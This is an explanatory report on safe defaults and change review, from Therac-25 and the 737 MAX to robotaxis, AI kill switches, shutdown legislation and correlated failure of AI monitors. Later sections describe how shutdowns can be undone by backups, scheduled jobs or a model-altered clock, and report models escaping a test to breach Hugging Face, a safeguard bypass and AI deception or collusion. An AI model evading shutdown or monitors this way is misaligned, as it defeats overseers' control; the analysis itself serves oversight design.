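The rule covers small changes as well as large ones, but the employer approves them itself. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so a dangerous change can escape review if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a burner's water valve gives its size and pressure rating but not its fail direction, a buyer could replace a valve that springs open with one that springs shut, and nobody would have to review it.

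Some changes that need review don't look like changes to a safety system. OSHA's *MOC System Design* lists a new compressor lubricant, a longer interval between inspections and fewer operators on a shift. The stuck breakers at Salem show why a change of lubricant needs review. The number of operators matters wherever a default gives them a few minutes to act by hand.

### Going back to the first step affected

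IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides work on an electronic safety system into steps, from hazard analysis through design and installation to operation. It has a separate clause for "overall modification and retrofit". The main tool for checking a change is an impact analysis. The software clauses quoted in exida's *So what's an impact analysis* require it to identify which parts of the program a modification affects and which earlier steps the engineers have to repeat.

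ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* explains that if a change could affect safety, engineers return to the first step it affects and work forward again. A competent person or team writes the analysis, and someone independent and equally competent reviews it.

How far back engineers need to go depends on the change. A corrected label on a screen may need only a new test. If a new recipe gives off more heat, they have to return to the hazard analysis, because the safe state may be different. An analysis that starts from the altered code can miss the effects of new operating conditions. On Ariane 5's new flight path, a conversion failed in code that nobody had altered.

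Installation can also go wrong after a sound analysis. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, states in its checklist that new software should replace earlier versions "completely and correctly". Knight Capital's technician updated only seven of eight servers, which left the earlier version on the eighth.

All these procedures start when somebody proposes a change, so they can miss gradual growth like that of Germany's solar systems. Periodic reviews are more likely to catch it. The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2011) recommends them for another reason: most process plants date from before IEC 61508 arrived in 1998, and many have gone years without an update.

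### Therac-25: the interlocks that hid a fault

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with a beam of electrons, or aim a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the target into place. If the stronger beam ran with the turntable in the wrong position, it would hit the patient directly.

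An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented overdoses. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died of their injuries.

Two of the accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made in that time. When it did, the program set the turntable for electrons but left the beam at X-ray strength. The first patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered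 in less than a second.

The Therac-20's software had the same fault. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago linked it to the fuses that blew and breakers that tripped when students typed unusual sequences into the older machine. The interlocks had stopped the beam each time. The Therac-20's good record was therefore little evidence that its software was safe without the interlocks.

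AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure. Applying the NRC's sixth question would have shown AECL that a fault that used to blow a fuse could now give a patient a lethal dose. AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware shutdown independent of the computer.

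### Boeing 737 MAX: a larger function with the old rating

Whereas AECL had removed a protection, Boeing made an automatic function more powerful while the 737 MAX was still in development. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed too large an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

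In the original design, MCAS worked only when the aircraft was flying fast and manoeuvring hard, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could activate without hard manoeuvring and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air accident (2019) gives the stabiliser's speed as 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement now took about nine seconds instead of two. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

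Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It kept this rating for the enlarged function, along with the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a reading would set off.

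Boeing had evidence that the assumption might be wrong. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of a US House of Representatives committee (2020).

MCAS also bypassed an older protection. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column triggered a switch that stopped an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made the switch ineffective while MCAS was running.

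On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

Boeing's original assessment of MCAS covered a small stabilizer movement that happened only at high speed and when two conditions were met. The size of the movement, the speed and the conditions had all since changed, and after take-off the pilots also had little height in which to recover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. Reviewers who saw one revision at a time could easily have missed the revisions' combined effect.

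The redesign that American regulators approved in 2020 compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Switching MCAS off is an acceptable default because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

### A short procedure

These rules and accidents suggest five steps that an engineer could apply to any default:

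1. List what the old default assumed about the operating state, the stored energy, the time available, the shared supplies and the people or equipment that depend on the service.
2. Mark every assumption that the change alters, including those about parts that nobody is replacing.
3. Work out what happens when power fails completely, when it fails partly and when it returns. Do the same for air, signals and data.
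4. Where the result is no longer safe, change the default or restore what it relied on, then repeat the third step.
5. Have an independent engineer check the work, and record the limits beyond which somebody must do it again.

The last step would have helped with both MCAS and the German inverters. Later engineers would have known when to reopen each assessment if someone had noted that the MCAS one held only up to 0.6 degrees of movement, and the inverter one only up to 3 GW of solar power with the same setting.

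### The procedure on an invented upgrade

In this invented example, a company makes resin in a reactor at 80°C by slowly adding an ingredient that reacts and gives off heat. Above 110°C, the mixture starts to decompose dangerously. If the power fails, springs close the feed valve and open the cooling valve, and water runs down from a tank on the roof.

The company adopts a stronger recipe to raise output. It also replaces the roof tank with a chilled-water loop driven by an electric pump. It does not change the two valves.

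| Assumption | Old plant | New plant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating state | Up to 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat still to come from unreacted ingredient | Up to 200 MJ |
| Stored energy for cooling | Water in the roof tank | None once the pump stops |
| Time available without cooling | Unlimited, because the mixture peaks at 100°C | About 25 minutes to reach 110°C |
| Shared supplies | Cooling needs no electricity | The pump and the controller share a switchboard |
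| Who else depends on the water | Nobody | A storage tank next door |

Warming the mixture by 1°C takes 5 MJ. Without cooling, the old recipe could warm it by 100 ÷ 5, or 20°C, from 80°C to 100°C. The new recipe could warm it by 40°C, to 120°C. If the new recipe's reaction gives off 6 MJ a minute, the mixture warms by 1.2°C a minute and reaches 110°C in 25 minutes. A real reaction would speed up as it warmed, leaving less time.

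The old default was therefore safe even if the cooling failed, though the company may never have known this. After the change, the default is safe only if the cooling works, and the cooling depends on the same supply whose loss triggers the default.

In a total power failure, the feed valve closes and the cooling valve opens as before, but no water flows. A partial failure, such as a brief voltage dip, is worse because it stops the pump but leaves the controller running, so the feed valve stays open. Fresh ingredient replaces what reacts, and the mixture warms until a high-temperature trip closes the feed valve at 90°C. The reaction still has 200 MJ of heat to release, which could then raise the mixture to 130°C. When power returns after a longer failure, the controller restarts by itself and reopens the feed valve, but the pump stays off until someone presses a button.

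The company could keep the roof tank as a backup. To keep the reactor below 110°C, the cooling has to remove at least 50 MJ. About 400 litres of water would absorb that much heat while warming by 30°C. A tank several times that size would allow for a faster reaction and for water that runs past without warming fully. The tank also needs its own pipe to the reactor, because the storage tank next door could otherwise drain it.

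Repeating the third step also shows that a roof-tank valve that opens only on loss of power would stay shut after a voltage dip, because the power is still on. A low-flow trip has to open that valve and close the feed. The feed should then stay closed until an operator has confirmed that the pump is running.

The independent checker might record that the analysis holds only for up to 200 MJ of unreacted ingredient and one neighbouring user of the loop. A reviewer who looked only at replaced parts would have examined the pump and pipes but might have missed both valves.

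### Is the review worth the delay?

Industry groups object that reviews can cost more than they are worth and delay upgrades that would make a plant safer. EPRI's *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002) argues that owners need to replace equipment cost-effectively to keep meeting safety requirements. NEI adds that digital technology can make components more reliable. The NRC agrees that it can help, because digital equipment can continuously report its own faults. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC also acknowledges that its rule requiring an amendment for a new method of analysis can discourage owners from using a more accurate one.

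Delaying a replacement to review it can also add risk. Suppose an old trip device misses one real demand in 100, its replacement would miss one in 1,000, and a demand comes once a year. A review that delays the replacement by two years causes 0.018 extra missed demands on average. But the review might also find a flaw that would make the new device fail at its first real demand. If the chance of finding such a flaw is above 1.8%, the review prevents more failures than it causes. That is a low threshold for a device that trips a reactor. For a chart recorder, a missed flaw might harm nobody, so even a short review could be hard to justify.

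This is the argument for graded review, in which the depth of the review depends on what a failure could do. The NRC's list of upgrades that probably need no approval is one example. NEI's risk-based method for digital systems is another, but NEI intended it for licence amendments, not for changes an owner makes alone.

Graded review depends on somebody assigning the right grade before the detailed work begins. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which meant less scrutiny, and based that rating on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested realistically. As with the scram valves' air supply, the low grade made it less likely that anyone would find the mistake that produced it.

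Good grading also takes experience. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior people. One safeguard is to complete the first two steps of the procedure before assigning a grade. For the resin plant, filling in a five-row table is enough to show that the cooling now depends on the power supply.

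## What is the safe state for an AI system, and which way should its kill switch fail?

The resin plant has an obvious safe state, with the feed off and the mixture cool. An AI system may not have one, because the same model can answer questions for one customer and run a warehouse for another. Stopping an AI system does not always make it safe, as two incidents with driverless cars in San Francisco show.

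### A robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) uses partly redacted reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what followed. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour before its final stop.

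According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise designed the software to respond to a collision either by pulling over out of traffic or by staying put, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, which need not be the least dangerous state available.

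The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel spin, and the software treated the spin as a fault in the car's movement. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Cruise estimated that a collision involving this flaw and a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At a million miles a month, a fleet would average one every ten months to eight years. The company recalled all 950 copies of its driverless software and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, in the state's view, the company had failed to disclose the dragging, as Cruise later acknowledged.

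Koopman would go further than the software fix and have a car wait briefly after any collision for remote staff to respond before it moves. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured pulling over quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking streets.

### Cars that waited for an answer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer.

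Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

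Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so staff had to manually retrieve the car after at most 63 of them. The total includes delays from ordinary traffic, so the backlog did not cause all of the stops.

Waymo and the city describe the effect on emergency services differently. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, and that its representative told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed crews in a "small number of instances". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor who described fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos while video of the scene played at a hearing.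 Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have had to free particular cars first.

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose ten remote workers answer requests from cars, each taking 30 seconds per request, for a total of 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and each new request takes five minutes to answer.

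Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo's account supports him. The company had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. As with Germany's solar inverters, the default became a problem when many more machines shared it.

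Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. But a car that still sends one needs a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also disabled cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stranded in the road.

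The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while Waymo's cars should have crossed or parked out of the way. Koopman's remedy for the Cruise case was to wait for remote staff, but waiting for remote staff caused the trouble in Waymo's case. Waiting may still be right after a collision, because collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights and seldom happen to many cars at once.

### An agent halfway through a database

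Software can also stop at a bad point in a task. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to move 100,000 customer records from an old table to a new one. The agent moves 1,000 records at a time and emails the customers in each batch after moving it. Someone shuts the agent down during the 41st batch.

Most databases can protect a batch of changes by letting a program group them into a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. If the connection breaks before the program confirms the transaction, the database undoes the changes and returns to a consistent state without anyone sending a command, much as a spring closes a valve.

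That protection covers only one batch. The new table now holds 40,000 customers and the old one 60,000, so a billing program that reads only one table will miss the customers in the other. Nobody can recall the 40,000 emails. The result could be worse if each batch had to change two databases together. In two-phase commit, a common method for doing this, each database first guarantees that it can make the change and then waits for a final instruction. If the coordinating program crashes before sending that instruction, both databases may keep the records locked until someone intervenes.

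Stopping the model may not even stop the work. An agent can schedule jobs that run later on other computers, and these will continue after the model has shut down. A safe halt would therefore need several things that the company has to prepare in advance:

1. The database refuses new batches from the agent and from any job it has started, and completes or undoes the current one.
2. A log outside the agent's control shows which batches and emails went out.
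3. A person or a separate program can finish the move or reverse it, using steps that someone has tested.
4. Nothing restarts the agent automatically.

The agent may be best able to tidy up its work, but the operator may be stopping it because it has misbehaved. One compromise is to give the agent a few seconds to finish its batch, then revoke its access to the database whether or not it has finished.

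The agent could avoid most of the danger by copying all the records while the old table stayed in use, keeping the copy up to date, and sending no emails until the end. The company would then switch its programs to the new table in one step. A halt any time before the switch would leave the old table complete and working.

### Stop commands and expiring permissions

The kill switch can fail, and its designer must choose what happens when it does. The comparison below is an original analysis that applies the engineering terms for relays and valves to AI systems, using illustrative figures.

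One kind of kill switch sends a stop command over a network to the computers running the model. This is energize-to-trip, because the model keeps running if the link is down. Another kind gives the model permission to run for a limited time, and a separate service keeps renewing it. This is de-energize-to-trip, like the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off. If the link stays down until the permission expires, everything that relies on the permission stops.

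| What happens | Stop command | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails while the model is behaving well | The model keeps running | The model stops needlessly when the permission expires |
| The link fails while the model is misbehaving | The model keeps running | The model stops when the permission expires |
| Someone needs to stop the model at once | The model stops in seconds | The model runs until the permission expires |
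| The renewal service renews without any check | No effect | The model keeps running |
| Nobody notices the misbehaviour | The model keeps running | The model keeps running |

Suppose the link for a stop command is down 0.1% of the time. If outages have nothing to do with emergencies, the command fails in one emergency in 1,000. But the cause of the emergency, such as a cyberattack or the agent itself, might also cut the link. If this happens in one emergency in 20, the command fails in about 5.1% of emergencies. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, as with two identical valves.

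A large model may also run at many sites. If it runs at 20 and the shutdown command reaches each one independently with 99% reliability, all 20 will stop only about 82% of the time. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that data centres have backup systems to preserve their work during an outage. A backup that moves interrupted work to another site could undo a shutdown.

An expiring permission has a different weakness. A short permission allows a quick stop, but a brief fault in the renewal service then stops every model that depends on it. Suppose the service renews permissions almost continuously but fails four times a year, for 30 minutes on average. If the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, a permission that lasts *T* minutes gives:

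Needless mass stops per year = 4 × e^(−*T*/30)

| Permission lasts | Longest wait for a wanted stop | Needless mass stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 a year |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | About one every two years |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | About one in 750 years |

The last figure is too optimistic, because a fire or a cyberattack can disable a service for days, and the formula gives such outages almost no probability. The table still shows the trade-off. An agent that can break into other companies' computers might do great harm in four hours, so a designer might accept several false stops a year to cut that time to ten minutes. Few hospitals would accept that many false stops in software that monitors patients.

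Using both kinds together gives the same advantage as Salem's two trip coils. The command stops the system quickly, and the expiry stops it if the link is dead. Both would still depend on any program that has to carry out the stop, and they should not rely on a clock that the model can change.

The designer also has to decide what the system does when its permission expires. It does not have to go dead at once:

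| What the system is doing | A reasonable response to expiry |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Save progress and stop |
| Changing a database | Complete or undo the current batch, then stop |
| Driving a car | Clear the junction, park and wait |
| Watching hospital patients | Alert staff, hand over to them, then stop |

Each response has to work without the link, because a lost link may be why the permission expired. The hospital's alarm, for example, can't depend on the network that carries the renewals.

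### Licences built into chips

Some researchers would put the expiring permission in the hardware. A 2024 post on the technology site Slashdot describes a proposal for AI chips with a digitally signed licence that a regulator would periodically renew and the chip's producer would administer. If the licence expired, the chip would stop working or slow down.

Such a chip could stop a model that its developer could no longer reach. Remote commands work well for models in data centres, but Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that a local device must be reachable to be switched off, and that its user may have tampered with it. With a licence, the developer doesn't need to reach the device, although a determined owner might still bypass the licence.

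The chip has no information about what its work is for, so it can't adapt its response to the task. It would respond the same way whether it was running a cyberattack or a hospital alarm. Slowing the chip isn't necessarily safer than stopping it, because a control program that answers too late can be as dangerous as one that doesn't answer, and harder to notice.

The researchers themselves warn that criminals could attack the mechanism. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects all built-in kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post in August 2025 that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way in, and that a single control fixed in hardware is always a bad idea. He contrasted kill switches with the feature for locking a lost phone, which is software that the owner controls.

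Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can disable, but its engineering point is valid. Whoever stole the signing key might disable a huge number of chips at once, or keep a dangerous system licensed indefinitely. Splitting the key among five organisations, any three of which could renew a licence, would reduce both risks. Two could go offline without stopping any chips, and a thief would need three of the five parts. But every copy of the chip would still share any flaw in its licence circuit, and hardware is hard to repair after sale.

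### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act uses the engineering term "safe state" in its rule on human oversight. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The rule does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. For systems built into products such as machinery, the rule applies from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

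Article 14 leaves the meaning of "safe state" to be worked out for each system, which makes sense because the answer varies so much. But it covers only the case where a person decides to stop the system. It does not specify what should happen if the stop button's connection fails, the kind of fault that Criterion 23 covers for American reactors. A robotaxi company could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a reliable stop button and still have no good plan for a phone network outage.

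### What the American bill would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

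The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
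- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

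Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and the company restart it later. It does not preserve customers' half-finished work. The telemetry might show what an agent had done to a database, but the bill does not define what telemetry must contain.

The bill's gentler measures are weaker than some summaries suggest. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, adds the ability to disable individual capabilities. Under the posted text, the department must *consider* whether its rules should require throttling, disabling a capability, or moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering all of this, it could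 still require only the four basic abilities.

The arrangement is energize-to-trip. Someone has to detect the incident, the department has to consult other officials and issue an order, and the company has to carry it out. If any step fails, the model keeps running. This is a defensible choice for a power that could take a service away from millions of people, but the order cannot be the only protection against a fast-moving fault. The company would also need its own automatic stop.

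### A narrow order that stopped everyone

A limited stop needs preparation, as US export controls showed in June 2026. The Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

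The only available switch cut off more access than the order required. The bill's requirement to be able to suspend particular accounts would help in some such cases, though it would not have helped Anthropic identify foreign nationals. British customers lost access without warning, according to Mondaq. Businesses that relied on either model had no time to arrange a replacement.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that every level of an AI system offers both narrow and broad ways to intervene. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. They advise officials to find the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, and to know beforehand who controls it. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, but several companies may have to act together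 to stop an agent that has escaped from its test environment.

### What does the fallback share with the model it replaces?

An earlier version of the model is an attractive fallback because the company already has it and has used it in service. Knight Capital's technicians had the same reason to revert to their old software, and reverting increased the firm's losses.

An earlier model may have been trained on much of the same data with similar methods, and may run on the same servers with the same tools and passwords. Anthropic said the June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If the government had told Anthropic to move customers to an earlier version, someone would first have had to check whether the same method worked on that version.

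The deployment may also have changed since the earlier version was in use. Customers may have given the new model access to payment systems because it made fewer mistakes, and the earlier version would inherit that access. A fallback version should therefore start with only the permissions it had when it was last tested, even if this leaves some tasks undone.

| Fallback | What it may share with the stopped model | When both could fail |
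|---|---|---|
| Earlier version from the same company | Training data, safeguards, servers, tools and passwords | The same trick defeats both sets of safeguards |
| Another company's model | Cloud provider, tools and passwords | The cloud service fails, or one government order covers both |
| Simple program with fixed rules | Input data and databases | The stopped model has already corrupted the data |
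| Staff working by hand | Data, screens and power | The staff have lost practice or are too few |

The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a company has computers ready for only a tenth of its customers, switching all of them over at once will overwhelm the fallback, much as the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. The company could serve hospitals and utilities first, but only if it had already identified them.

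The bill mentions backups and infrastructure together, which gives the department a reason to ask about these things. It does not require a fallback to be independent of the model it replaces, or require anyone to test the fallback.

### Can the model help with its own shutdown?

A kill switch works from outside the model, but a model that cooperates can shut down in a more orderly way. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal, the code would require them to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

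Under the code, the database agent would stop when told to, even with 59 batches left. That is the right priority if the company has made sure an unfinished job does no harm. If it hasn't, an agent that obeys will leave the same two half-filled tables as a sudden disconnection would.

If a rule depends on the model's training, the same flawed training could also cause both the misbehaviour and the failure of the rule meant to end it. The agent's cooperation is therefore useful for the first few seconds of a shutdown, while it finishes its batch, but the step that cancels its access should work even if it resists.

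### The case for and against a legal requirement

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that goes wrong. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (August 2026), he cites models that had already broken into other companies' computers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

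Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the bill's shutdown power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". He fears that officials could abuse a switch over a communications technology, and that American developers would fall behind foreign ones the law does not cover.

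*Reason* notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it might have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure. The concern about a single point of failure applies less to this bill than to a universal chip licence, because each company would control its own switch. The concern about free speech is harder to dismiss, because a company would have to obey an order before a court reviewed it.

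*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty response to one incident. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the breach public. The incident is also a weak argument for the bill because the emergency power might not have applied to it. Covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, and this one began inside a test.

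Legal scholars writing in *Lawfare*, a site on law and national security, focus on how officials would use the power. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view that the June order showed that the government has enormous power over AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers the switches, what they shut off and when their use is justified.

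The bill answers part of this. It names the department that may give the order, lists the incidents that justify one, requires a proportionate response and allows an appeal to a federal court. That is more than the export-control order offered. But some of the triggers are broad, so what gets shut off would depend mostly on rules that nobody has written. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a trivial error by an AI office assistant might fit that definition.

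The department would have 90 days to require companies to have a shutdown capability, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore build their switches before they had any official guidance on what a safe halt involves. The department would have to revisit its requirements every year, and it could use the first revision to require companies to test a shutdown with the network cut, agents in the middle of their tasks and the fallback carrying its full load.

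## Can AI monitors fail together, and what should happen when one stops working?

A company can use a kill switch in time only if someone or something detects that its AI system is misbehaving. Agents take too many steps for people to read them all, so developers rely on monitors, which may be other models, simple programs or people, to raise an alarm or block an action. Two monitors built on language models may miss the same problems. Monitors also break down, and their designers have to decide whether the agent keeps running without one.

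### Ten safeguards or one?

Many AI developers describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the layers failing separately, using the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the safeguards were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing. Even a beta factor of 5%, which is low by engineering standards, would make all ten fail together about once in 200 times.

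Dung and Mai then assess seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are already practical for today's models. In one, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the higher-rated ones. In another, an AI rates the answers according to written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

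The other four are less established or work differently. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.

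| Condition that might defeat a technique | Techniques exposed, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
| The model starts deceiving its trainers early on | 4 |
| Training on one narrow harmful task makes the model misbehave widely | 4 |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | 4 |
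| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers will not accept the cost of the technique | 2, and 1 unclear |

Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared failure condition, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. The three practical techniques share five of the seven conditions because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly makes both fail.

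Dung and Mai based these judgements on published research and did not run experiments. For example, they decided that collusion does not threaten training on human ratings, because no second AI takes part. Some of the judgements are shaky. In their discussion, they suggest that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as prone to neither.

The table also can't supply a beta factor, because it marks a technique as exposed if the condition creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, and two techniques exposed to the same condition may still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training. This difference is a reason to add a monitor to a well-trained model, but it does not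 show that a second monitor would fail independently of the first.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

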